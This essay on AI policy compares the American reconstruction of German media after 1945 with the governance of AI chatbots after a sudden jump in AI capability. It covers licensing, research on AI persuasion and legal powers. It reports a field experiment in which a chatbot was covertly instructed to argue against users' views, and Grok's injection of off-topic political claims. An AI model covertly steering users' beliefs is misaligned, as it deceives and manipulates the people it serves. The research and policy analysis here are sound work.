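# The American reconstruction of German media after 1945 as a precedent for governing AI information systems after a capability shock

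## What the Americans did with German media, and what question it raises for AI

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States governed part of defeated Germany and remade the press and radio there. Its military government closed the German newspapers and stations in its zone, replaced them with its own publications and broadcasts, and then handed the press and most of the stations to Germans it had chosen. The Information Control Division (ICD) did this work, and from early 1946 it was part of the American occupation government, the Office of Military Government, United States (OMGUS).

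Many people now learn about public affairs from AI chatbots and AI search summaries, and a sudden jump in what AI can do could disrupt that supply of information faster than laws and institutions can respond. Like the Americans in 1945, a society trying to repair it would have to establish what is broken, choose the people who will run the replacement, check their work and decide when to stop checking. Some of the American methods may be worth copying, but others may have worked only because Germany had lost a war and had no say.

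### From the Propaganda Ministry to military government

Under Hitler the Propaganda Ministry controlled what Germans read and heard. German law subjected the media to the ministry's review, approval and guidance, but the Allies later struck out these requirements in the Military Government of Germany's *Law No. 191*. The post office maintained the radio transmitters, and a state corporation under the ministry supplied the programmes. According to the Office of Military Government (U.S. Zone)'s *Military Government Weekly Information Bulletin* (1946), the government tried to keep people from listening to foreign stations by promoting a cheap, low-powered receiver at about 35 Reichsmarks and building many weak transmitters that sent out the same programme on one frequency.

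Germany surrendered unconditionally in May 1945, and the Allies divided it into American, British, French and Soviet zones. The American zone included Bavaria, Hesse, Württemberg-Baden and the port of Bremen, and the Americans also held a sector of Berlin. *The U.S. Army in the Occupation of Germany 1944-1946* (Ziemke, 1975) puts the zone at "considerably less than one third" of the country. Each power ran the media in its zone differently. *The History of U.S. Information Control in Post-War Germany* (Warkentin, 2016) describes the Soviets as quick and unsubtle, the British as content to put suitable people in office, and the French as more concerned with their own recovery than with changing German minds.

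The ICD grew out of a wartime propaganda unit, the Psychological Warfare Division of SHAEF (Supreme Headquarters Allied Expeditionary Force, the joint command of the Western Allies). Its founding is usually dated to 12 May 1945, four days after the war in Europe ended, though Warkentin gives 13 July for the change of name. The two dates probably mark different steps, since the military government approved its first "information control" regulation on 12 May and the Anglo-American staff split into an American division and a British one around July. Warkentin writes that the wartime staff moved to the ICD as a group and kept their wartime approach. General Robert McClure, who had led the Psychological Warfare Division, led the ICD, with CBS president William Paley as a deputy. The ICD was separate from the military government until February 1946, when it became part of OMGUS.

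### Close, publish, license

Before the surrender, the planners had divided the work into three phases in SHAEF's *Manual for the Control of German Information Services* (1945), which the Psychological Warfare Division drafted in 1944. The manual defined "information services" to include sheet music, circuses and carnivals as well as newspapers and radio, but not the post, the telegraph or the telephone.

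In the first phase, Law No. 191 banned the printing and publication of newspapers, magazines, books and posters "until further order", shut broadcasting stations, news agencies, cinemas and theatres, and forbade anyone to carry on the Propaganda Ministry's functions. The planners wanted the shutdown to make it clear that the Nazi machine was gone, and to give the occupiers time for the "reconnaissance" they needed before they could license Germans. They expected the shutdown to last longest in press and radio, and allowed for music and theatre to return earlier, once they had been separated from the political uses the Nazis had made of them.

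In phase two the Allies filled the gap with their own newspapers and radio stations, which they openly identified as the armies'. A station inside Germany identified itself as a station of the military government. Germans could set type and run machines but had no editorial role. SHAEF's planners also meant this phase to teach. They wanted news from a non-German source to remind people every day that the old order had ended, and to show them what factual reporting looked like.

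For a time the occupiers also planned to keep foreign newspapers out of Germany. *Military Will Control All German Publicity*, a news report from Washington dated 10 May 1945, reported an announcement by Elmer Davis, head of the US Office of War Information, that foreign publications would stay barred indefinitely. American newspapers protested, and President Truman replied that he and General Eisenhower favoured a free flow of information as far as military security allowed. According to Time's *You'll Find Out*, the reply changed little, because the army would still supervise both the foreign and the local press in Germany.

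Phase three was a gradual handover to Germans under Allied supervision, at a pace that would differ by region and medium. According to the manual, only Germans could re-educate Germans, and the few who were willing and able to do it would need protection and oversight for a long time. In *Law No. 191 Amended (1)*, the Military Government of Germany replaced the flat ban with a ban on anything it had not authorised. Under its *Information Control Regulation No. 1* (1945), anyone who wanted to publish, broadcast, run a news agency or produce a film or play had to obtain a licence. Booksellers, newsagents and lending libraries had a general permission if they met certain conditions, and so did printers, provided they printed for licensed publishers.

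The control therefore fell most heavily on the fairly small number of people who decided what appeared. In book publishing, for example, the zone had 286 licensed publishers at the end of 1946, against 9,165 registered dealers, printers and lending libraries, according to OMGUS's *Military Government Weekly Information Bulletin* (1947). The licensed newspapers and the Americans' own paper, *Die Neue Zeitung*, had a combined circulation of more than five million, according to the same issue. The *Bulletin*'s counts of licences and copies are good evidence, but its praise for the results is less reliable because it was the occupation's house magazine.

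| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1944 | SHAEF's Psychological Warfare Division drafts the manual |
| 8 May 1945 | The war in Europe ends |
| 12 May 1945 | The ICD begins; the military government approves the licensing regulation |
| Autumn 1945 | The Americans launch *Die Neue Zeitung* for German readers |
| 1 January 1946 | OMGUS begins work; 23 German newspapers in the zone hold licences |
| February 1946 | The ICD joins OMGUS |
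| 26 October 1946 | The military government licenses the news agency DENA and hands it to the newspaper licensees as a cooperative |
| 31 December 1946 | The number of licensed newspapers reaches 44 |
| October 1947 | The military governor, General Lucius Clay, makes the turn to anti-communist campaigning public |
| 1948 | The ICD becomes the Information Services Division |
| Early 1949 | Direct American control of the zone's German radio stations ends |
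| 1949 | Press licensing ends and OMGUS dissolves |

The phases overlapped. *Die Neue Zeitung* belonged to phase two but continued to appear alongside the licensed papers of phase three. Radio lagged behind the press. Hartenian (1987), in *The Role of Media in Democratizing Germany*, notes that the German stations were subject to censorship before broadcast until early 1949, long after licensed newspapers had begun printing without it. "The American model" therefore refers to several arrangements that ran at the same time, and a measure that suited one medium did not always suit another.

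### Capability shocks and AI information systems

A capability shock is a jump in what AI can do that comes faster than institutions can adapt to it. Because the definition depends on how fast institutions adapt, steady technical progress can also produce a shock. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* illustrates this with computer chess, an example it takes from Andy Jones of the AI company Anthropic. For forty years chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength. At that steady rate, a grandmaster went from expecting to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 to expecting to lose 90 percent ten years later.

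Forecasters disagree about how abrupt AI progress will be, but the definition does not depend on settling most of that disagreement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, assumes that ordinary scaling will bring no large discontinuity. A footnote adds that a drastic enough acceleration would still count as a discontinuity, because it would have similar implications. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists regulatory capacity, democratic procedures and legal frameworks among the things that might fall behind in such an acceleration.

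The news business offers a mild example. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in late 2022. *Civic Information Architecture* (Zuckerman, 2026) reports that more than three years later, in the summer of 2026, the *New York Times* was still suing OpenAI and Microsoft for training chatbots on its stories, and that it remained unclear whether courts would treat such training as fair use.

Everyone in the American zone knew by the middle of May 1945 that the old regime was finished, but a capability shock may not be so obvious when it happens. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research and the gains pile up inside laboratories before outsiders can observe them. A few companies would then know first, and a government that wanted to act would depend on them to tell it.

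The system at risk is the AI information system, meaning a chatbot, search summary or generated feed through which people learn about public affairs, together with the model and the company behind it. The definition includes the company because of what Zuckerman calls platform power, the control that the owner of a social network, search engine or chatbot has over what its users see. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Most of them are probably not asking about politics at any given moment, and a weekly user is not equivalent to a newspaper copy. But some forty editorial offices produced the five million copies in the American zone, while OpenAI alone produces the answers its users see.

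Search summaries show how readily people stop at the answer they are given. Zuckerman cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study of 900 volunteers' browsing. Of those who saw an AI summary, 8 percent clicked a search result and 1 percent clicked a link in the summary, while about three times as many ended their session as clicked a result. Newspapers whose reporting the summaries use also lose money as a result, and Zuckerman warns that the supply of new reporting could run out.

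SHAEF's planners also took for granted a distinction between broadcasting, which their manual covered, and the telephone, which it did not. An AI information system has features of both. A chatbot answers one person in what feels like a private exchange, but the same central source is answering millions of others. Rules made for newspapers or for private correspondence will each miss part of this.

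### How to test the comparison

Nobody seems to have compared the American licensing of German media with the governance of AI in any detail. The closest work is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Platform Accountability Through Digital Poison Cabinets*, which discusses a different post-war practice. German libraries kept Nazi writings in restricted collections, each known as a *Giftschrank* or poison cabinet, that only accredited scholars could read. The essay proposes that social media companies keep the posts they remove in a similar collection, which independent archivists would help run. It doesn't discuss choosing editors or licensing publishers. Any comparison with AI therefore has to start from the historical record and take each American measure in turn.

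The essay does contain a warning about method. East Germany kept poison cabinets too, and used them to lock Western ideas away from most of its own researchers. The same cabinet preserved evidence in one place and enforced a single story in another, depending on who held the keys. So it is not enough to observe that a measure existed in 1945 and that Germany later became a democracy. For each measure there are four things to establish:

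1. what the Americans actually did;
2. the mechanism by which it had its effect;
3. the conditions which that mechanism needed;
4. whether those conditions would hold after a capability shock, in a society that disagrees about what is wrong.

A minor provision of Law No. 191 ordered that the Propaganda Ministry's funds, equipment and records stay intact, and that its officials remain at their posts and answer for them. It probably worked by making the people who knew where everything was personally responsible for its survival. That required an identifiable holder of the records and a penalty the holder believed would be enforced. An AI company is identifiable, and a court or regulator can penalise it without occupying the country, so an order to preserve old model versions, training records and logs could work in much the same way. The order would fail for open-weight models, which anyone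 can download and run privately, because no company holds the logs. It would also raise a privacy problem, because the logs contain people's conversations. With those two exceptions, the measure carries over to AI quite well. It would be much harder to carry over the closure of every newspaper at once, which took an army.

Much of the argument depends on the last clause of the fourth question. The Americans did not need Germans to agree with them about what had gone wrong; SHAEF's manual based their right to place control where they liked on "the fact of victory". In a functioning democracy, political parties dispute what has gone wrong. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, as Zuckerman recounts, the main social media companies suspended or removed Donald Trump's accounts because they feared further violence. Republicans saw this as censorship, and Florida and Texas passed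 laws against it. One federal appeals court upheld the Texas law and another struck down Florida's, and in July 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back for more analysis. Anyone proposing to regulate what chatbots tell people about politics would face the same dispute.

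## Establishing what is broken and who may intervene

Before the Allied armies closed any German newspapers, they had identified what was wrong with the German press and had a legal basis for intervening. Both were easy to establish because the Nazi Party owned most of what Germans read, a ministry directed the rest, and military conquest gave the Allies whatever powers they chose to claim. A government facing a capability shock would find it harder to show what is broken and to establish its authority to act. It would also have to do both together, because the powers that courts in a democracy allow usually depend on the harm the government can prove.

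### Who owned the Nazi press and who directed it

Germany had 4,700 newspapers when the Nazis took power in 1933 and no more than 1,100 by 1944, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Press in the Third Reich*. Private and institutional owners still held about half of the remaining papers, but with a combined circulation of only about 4.4 million. The Nazi Party's 325 newspapers, with their regional editions, had a circulation of 21 million. The party therefore had about 83 percent of the circulation with roughly 30 percent of the titles, so counting titles alone would have made the German press look much more varied than it was.

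By 1936 the Nazi Party already owned two-thirds of newspaper circulation outright, according to Time's *Hitler's Paper Yoke*, which draws on the historian Oron Hale's book *The Captive Press in the Third Reich*. Hale (1964) describes how the party forced the transfer of important papers to camouflaged holding companies controlled by its central publishing house, the Eher Verlag. Readers therefore could not rely on the masthead to learn who owned a paper. By 1941 the Eher Verlag was the largest publishing house in German history, according to USHMM.

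The regime directed even the newspapers it did not own. Twice a day the Propaganda Ministry sent every paper the *Tagesparole*, or word of the day, which prescribed its content in detail, including headlines and the insults to use for President Roosevelt. The papers were so uniform that Hitler, according to *Time*, complained that it was no pleasure to read fifteen of them with nearly the same text. The state already controlled radio when Hitler became chancellor.

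Both kinds of control have counterparts in AI. Many chatbots and apps run on a few companies' models, so a count of products would mislead just as a count of newspaper titles would. A company also gives its chatbot standing instructions, called a system prompt, that apply to every conversation, and a single change to them can alter the answers millions of people receive. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the episode to illustrate the fear that companies could steer what their users believe. Grok's users noticed at once because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. A better-chosen instruction would be harder to spot, so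 a diagnosis would have to cover system prompts and training methods as well as ownership.

### What radio changed, and where it backfired

Ownership shares show who could speak to Germans but not how far anyone persuaded them. The best evidence of persuasion comes from radio. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with better and worse radio reception and followed them as the content of the broadcasts changed. Reception depended largely on the distance to a transmitter and the terrain in between, which the study assumes had little to do with local politics. If that holds, differences in how the places voted can be attributed to radio rather than to the kind of people who bought receivers.

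Radio's effect on Nazi support depended on who controlled the stations. When the democratic Weimar government introduced pro-government political news, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the stations broadcast pro-Nazi material, and the effect reversed in the campaign for the last competitive election that March. Radio then helped the Nazis enrol party members while they consolidated the dictatorship. Later, it incited antisemitic acts and led ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities.

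These effects varied widely by place. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio was most effective where antisemitism had historically been high. Where it had been low, people exposed to the broadcasts did less of what the regime wanted. Controlling a channel therefore does not ensure influence over its whole audience. Repairing an information system by putting a trusted government in charge of it is also risky, because a later government may use that control for opposite ends. In 1933 the Nazis took over a broadcasting service that had until recently worked against them.

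The occupiers had none of this evidence. They assumed that twelve years of propaganda had worked, and nobody made them prove it, because the stated purpose of Law No. 191 was to keep the Allied forces secure and achieve their commander's objectives.

### What experiments on AI persuasion have measured

After a capability shock, a government might suspect three problems: chatbots that persuade people on a mass scale, a public that depends on a few companies, and more generated text than anyone can check. Researchers have measured a good deal about persuasion, but most claims about the other two are still forecasts.

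*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 responses from UK adults who had talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. The estimated shift for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. In one experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

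Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims, but those claims were more often wrong. In the most persuasive combination, 29.7 percent of claims were inaccurate, against 16.0 percent on average. The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. The errors look more like a by-product of producing so many claims.

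The result most relevant to a capability shock is that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. A sudden jump in raw capability might therefore matter less to public opinion than a company's decision to train for persuasion. The team also trained a program to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies. It raised the score of a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, as much as one version of GPT-4o. Inspecting only the big companies would therefore miss some persuasive models.

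Experiments around real elections found smaller shifts. Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, and the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters*. In a Canadian experiment with more than 1,500 voters, the effect was nearly three times as large. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare these results with a realistic estimate for political advertising, which shifts vote choice by less than one point.

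Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones. This held across different models and in all three countries they studied (the third was Poland). The finding matters for the second fault, dependence on a few companies, because the usual remedy, more competition, would not correct an error that the competing models share.

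All of these people had agreed to a political conversation, and according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), those in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one, gave people four weeks to get used to it, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

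The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a ballot measure on the same question, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

The covert version failed mainly because conversations seldom gave the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the failure, though. Participants whose earlier habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the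 fewest openings, yet their views changed no more. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that tried this would probably lose some customers.

This is the most reassuring evidence available, but it has limits. Velez and colleagues changed only the model's instructions and did not train it to persuade. They tested one issue for eight weeks, and few Americans have firm views on it, which should have made persuasion easier. Participants could also use any other media they liked. No experiment of this kind can reproduce the situation in Germany in 1944, when people no longer had alternative sources.

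Changing what people do may be easier than changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain, measuring how many signed a real petition under their own names. A conversation with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. Nazi radio likewise had the most effect where people were already disposed to agree. Signing a petition takes very little effort, so it is weak evidence about more serious acts. But a government that only polled opinions after a shock could miss a change in behaviour.

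### Which fears are still forecasts

The claim that a company could swing an election by secretly instructing its chatbot is a forecast, and the field experiment counts against it for now. For that to happen, people would have to raise politics with chatbots far more often than they do. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with its model Claude in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Those shares could rise, and even small shares involve many people when the number of conversations is very large.

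People already depend on a few AI companies, but nobody has measured the harm this does to political knowledge. The harm would probably be greatest if one model pulled far ahead of its rivals and most people moved to it, which is a plausible result of a capability shock. In Nazi Germany, the damage came from a monopoly combined with central direction. AI is already quite concentrated, but so far there is little proof of central direction, apart from episodes such as Grok's.

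The evidence on mass-produced AI text is even thinner. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, conversations with AI models were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same models. A written message thus has roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, at least on people paid to read it. Outside an experiment, nobody reads most generated text, so the number of articles produced is a poor measure of the harm. It is more likely that the text harms editors and readers by making them spend more time sorting and checking.

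After a shock, investigators would therefore need information that ownership records don't contain: how often political content reaches people through AI systems, whether the systems' answers have changed, and how many people have no other source. Outsiders can gather some of this. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so auditors could detect a change by repeatedly asking it the same questions. For the rest, investigators would need the companies' logs and the power to demand them.

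### What defeat allowed in 1945

The Allies claimed authority in Germany before it surrendered. General Eisenhower claimed supreme legislative, judicial and executive power over occupied territory in a proclamation printed in the Military Government of Germany's *Proclamation, Laws, Ordinances and Notices* (1944). The Allies' joint command then approved Law No. 191 on 24 November 1944, when its troops held only a strip of western Germany. In the Military Government's original version, anyone who broke the law could face any lawful punishment, "including death".

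Unconditional surrender extended this authority to the whole country. In a declaration on 5 June 1945, the four Allied governments assumed supreme authority over Germany and required its officials and people to carry out Allied demands unconditionally. A further agreement that September required German authorities to follow any Allied direction on the "use, control and censorship of all media for influencing expression and opinions", including advertising and exhibitions.

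The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the American commander's orders, the *Directive to Commander in Chief of United States Forces of Occupation* (1945), known as JCS 1067, in April 1945 and released them publicly in October. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Directive JCS 1067*, the rules officially stayed in force until mid-1947. The directive based the military government's rights on Germany's "unconditional surrender or total defeat", and the Joint Chiefs told Eisenhower to interpret his authority broadly. He was to treat Germany as a defeated enemy, not a liberated country, and to permit freedom of speech and of the press only as far as military interests and the bans on Nazi and unauthorised political activity allowed.

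JCS 1067 contained little about the media. It barred active Nazis from the press and publishing and directed Eisenhower to seek agreement with the other three powers on controlling public information, with details to follow separately. If the four powers could not agree, each commander followed his own government's orders in his own zone. The Americans could therefore build their own system without waiting for Soviet, British or French consent.

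No German court could review any of this. Eisenhower's proclamation suspended the courts, and each needed written permission to reopen. Law No. 2 forbade reopened courts to hear any case about the meaning or validity of a military government enactment, and voided any decision they made in one. Judges needed the military government's consent to sit, and they swore an oath to obey its enactments. The occupiers still wanted German judges to apply the rule of law to other Germans, and the same set of laws restored some basic protections, including a ban on punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them.

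German voters had no say either. Germans needed the commander's authorisation for any political activity, and Eisenhower's *Proclamation No. 1* for the American zone required everyone to obey his orders "immediately and without question". Germans in the zone voted in local elections from early 1946, but the councils they elected could not overrule the military governor. Only American voters had any power over him, and they had little reason to follow newspaper licensing in Hesse.

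### Powers that exist now

Nothing in American or European law comes close to this. The existing powers that a government might use on an AI information system are all narrower, and courts can review all of them.

| Power | Who holds it | What it permits | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law No. 191, 1944 | The Allied commander, later the American military governor | Closing any medium, with penalties up to death | His own superiors |
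| Crisis mechanism, EU Digital Services Act | The European Commission, on the recommendation of a board of national regulators | Ordering very large platforms and search engines to reduce their part in a serious threat to public security or health, for three months and at most three more | EU courts |
| Transparency duties, EU AI Act | EU and national regulators | Fining companies that fail to disclose or mark AI output | EU and national courts |
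| Section 706, US Communications Act | The President | Closing or taking over radio stations in a war or proclaimed emergency, and wire networks in a war or threat of war | Congress and federal courts |
| US antitrust law | The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the states | Asking a court to ban exclusive deals, order data sharing or break up a company | The courts, which decide from the start |

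In the United States, the First Amendment rules out the nearest equivalent of closing the press. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that had let a judge shut a newspaper as a public nuisance. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which returned cases over Florida and Texas social media laws to lower courts, the majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to improve the ideological balance. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In May 2025, in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that stage that they are protected speech. Even if the company had no speech rights in the answers, its users could argue that they have a right to receive them.

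Congress has not tried to fill the gap. The frontier AI bills that circulated in autumn 2026 were meant to address catastrophic risk, not what models tell people about politics. The federal rules on ideological neutrality in AI apply to systems the government buys.

The European Union has gone further by creating a crisis mechanism, but each company chooses its own measures, and the Commission can only object that they are inadequate. The mechanism covers only platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. A chatbot that searches the web fits that description better than one that answers from its training alone, and in a crisis a company's lawyers would use that difference to argue that its chatbot is not covered.

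The AI Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and must mark generated text, images and sound so that software can recognise them. An amendment agreed in May 2026 gave companies until December to mark the output of systems already on the market. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That exception revives an old idea from press law that a named person should answer for what is published.

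Disclosure could help somewhat. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave people short warnings about AI persuasion before a political conversation with a chatbot. In the pooled results of all their experiments, the warnings cut the persuasive effect by 48 percent and did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. But they contained more than the bare notice the AI Act requires, so a label reading "AI-generated" may have less effect. People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day.

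Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. This comes closest to a rule about what an AI may tell people. Because the ban requires significant harm, a regulator who uncovered a covert campaign like the one Velez and colleagues ran would have to argue that a shift of 0.034 standard deviations met that threshold.

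### When nobody has been defeated

All the Allied powers over German media depended on Germany's defeat. When the Allies took over in 1945, the people who had controlled those media were dead, in hiding or under arrest. After a capability shock, nobody would have surrendered, and the companies whose models caused the disruption might end up richer and more necessary than before. They would hold the logs investigators needed and employ most of the people able to interpret them. Government departments would probably be using their models. The government would be negotiating with the owners of a system that its own voters use every day and may not want interrupted.

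This objection defeats any proposal to copy the blackout or to license everyone who answers questions about politics. But a government may still be able to act, because AI companies need courts to enforce their contracts, as well as electricity, chips and investors, all within some state's jurisdiction. They also have rivals who would gladly help a regulator restrain a market leader.

Competition law is the best-tested source of authority over AI companies. In June 1945, a month after the Allies amended Law No. 191, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Associated Press v. United States* that the news agency could not use its membership rules to keep its members' competitors from getting its news. The Court rejected the agency's First Amendment defense, holding that freedom of the press gave no one a right to stop others from publishing. While the United States was using military orders to deal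 with control over news in Germany, it did so at home through a lawsuit that left every editor in place and changed only who could get the agency's reports. An order requiring a dominant AI company to open its system to competitors or share data with them would work similarly.

Antitrust litigation would also be slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not order remedies until September 2025. He barred exclusive distribution contracts, including those for Google's Gemini chatbot app, but refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser. By then chatbots had changed the search market. The American Military Government in Germany could close a newspaper in an afternoon, and its whole period of press control was shorter than the nearly five years the Google case took to reach remedies.

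Emergency law is faster, but its reach is uncertain and its record is worse. Congress wrote section 706 for transmitters and cables, and a president who used it on a chatbot would face an immediate court challenge. Courts have checked emergency power before. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months. Germany's experience is a reason not to rely on emergency powers at all, because a government that can declare an information emergency can also invent one. According to USHMM, the new Nazi government used radio, press and newsreels in early 1933 to stoke fear of a Communist uprising, then used that fear to bring in measures that ended civil liberties, including the emergency decree after the Reichstag fire, which suspended the freedom of the press.

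With a court's approval, a government could make AI companies preserve and hand over records, disclose their instructions to their models, admit auditors and stop excluding rivals. It could not decide who may publish, and in the United States it could not prescribe political balance. It could still adopt one part of the Allied method, the timing. The Allies had Law No. 191 ready almost six months before the war in Europe ended. A legislature could pass its law before a shock, while the companies are still arguing about hypothetical cases. The law could specify the evidence needed to bring the powers into force, the measures allowed, the court that would review them and the date on which the powers would lapse.

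## Choosing who will edit

The American programme centred on deciding who could publish, a power that courts would deny a government today. Licences went to individuals, so the quality of the new press depended on whom the ICD chose. Its officers needed editors who had kept clear of the Nazis and could produce a newspaper, and after twelve years of dictatorship few Germans met both conditions.

### How the Americans screened candidates

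Very few people chose the editors. In March 1945 the two units that would control the zone's media had 192 men between them, including 65 officers, according to *Amerikanische Lizenzpolitik und deutsche Pressetradition* (Frei, 1986), a history of one licensed newspaper in Bavaria. Until September 1945 the units needed approval from headquarters in Bad Homburg for every licensee they proposed. First they had to find candidates. Officers searching Bavaria for theatre people travelled mostly by jeep because there was no post and few telephones, OMGUS reported in its bulletin of 26 January 1946. The press officers worked under the same conditions.

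The ICD excluded anyone who had held a responsible post in publishing or journalism under the Nazis. According to Frei, it also turned down people who could not show that they had opposed the regime or suffered under it. Someone who had kept quiet for twelve years might find a job on a licensed newspaper but was unlikely to run one.

Applicants filled in the *Fragebogen*, a questionnaire of 131 questions about their jobs, income, memberships, publications, speeches and vote in November 1932. The Americans could check claims about party membership against the Nazi Party's card index, which had turned up in a paper mill near Munich. The ICD then placed people on graded lists. People on the "white" list could hold leading positions, and the ICD divided them into those who had a record of opposition and those who only had a clean record. People on the "grey" list were either acceptable for lesser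 jobs or unacceptable for any job with influence, and those on the "black" list were barred from the media.

Questionnaires could mislead in either direction. OMGUS's theatre officer in Munich complained that some performers had been "too clever to join the party" while moving in the same circles as its leaders. Other actors were party members on paper but had no record of helping the regime. His remedy was to know the theatre and its people well, which is hard to write into a procedure. His section also opened a registration office, where German former agents and actors collected the names of nearly 4,000 performers. The office could not clear anyone politically, but its staff could turn away some obvious cases before an American saw them.

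The ICD also examined the personalities of some candidates. At a screening centre in Bad Orb, set up by the New York psychiatrist David Levy, candidates took written and inkblot tests, joined group discussions and talked to a psychiatrist about their families and politics. Levy thought that a strict, father-dominated upbringing had made Germans receptive to Nazism, so he looked for people whose lives had departed from that pattern. Erik Reger, who became editor of Berlin's *Tagesspiegel*, spent seven days there under questioning, according to *Time*. He had written anti-Nazi novels before the war, then escaped the Gestapo's notice by dropping his pen name and living under his real name, Hermann Dannenberger. The Americans probably learned no more about him from a week of tests than they could have from his novels.

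The best figures on how many applicants were approved come from theatre licensing. By January 1946 the Bavarian section had handled about 450 applications and approved 140, or 31 percent, though some of the rest were probably still pending. In the press, 81 licensees were running 41 newspapers in October 1946, according to the Office of Military Government for Germany, U.S.'s *Military Government Information Bulletin* (1947). Frei counts 62 licensed newspapers in the zone by the end, 27 of them in Bavaria, while *Time* gave a total of 57.

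In December 1945 General Clay, then the deputy military governor, argued in a memorandum that the military government should move as soon as possible from selecting people to disapproving them. *The Role of Media in Democratizing Germany* cites the memorandum as an example of Clay's advice not always being followed. The difference between the two methods matters for anyone hoping to borrow from the Americans, because a regulator who can only object has to give a reason that a court can examine, while one who selects can pass over a hundred people without explaining why.

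### Why a short supply spoils a good screen

How well a screen works depends on who applies as well as on the test. Suppose, for illustration, that a screen passes 85 percent of suitable people and 20 percent of unsuitable ones, and that 500 people apply.

| | 100 of the 500 are unsuitable | 400 of the 500 are unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people who pass | 340 | 85 |
| Unsuitable people who pass | 20 | 80 |
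| All who pass | 360 | 165 |
| Share of those passed who are unsuitable | about 6% | about 48% |

Both columns use the same test. When most applicants are unsuitable, even a low error rate lets in nearly as many unsuitable people as there are suitable applicants.

A second check screens out more unsuitable applicants but also rejects more suitable ones. If the 165 people in the second case go through another screen with the same error rates, about 88 pass, and roughly 18 percent of those are unsuitable. Together, the two screens reject 28 of the original 100 suitable applicants. This calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. Someone who had avoided joining the party would have passed any number of checks based on membership records, so it made sense for the Americans to combine paperwork with interviews and local enquiries.

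Delay also caused problems. The OMGUS officer reported that applicants waiting for an answer on theatre licences watched blacklisted performers earn large fees by entertaining American troops.

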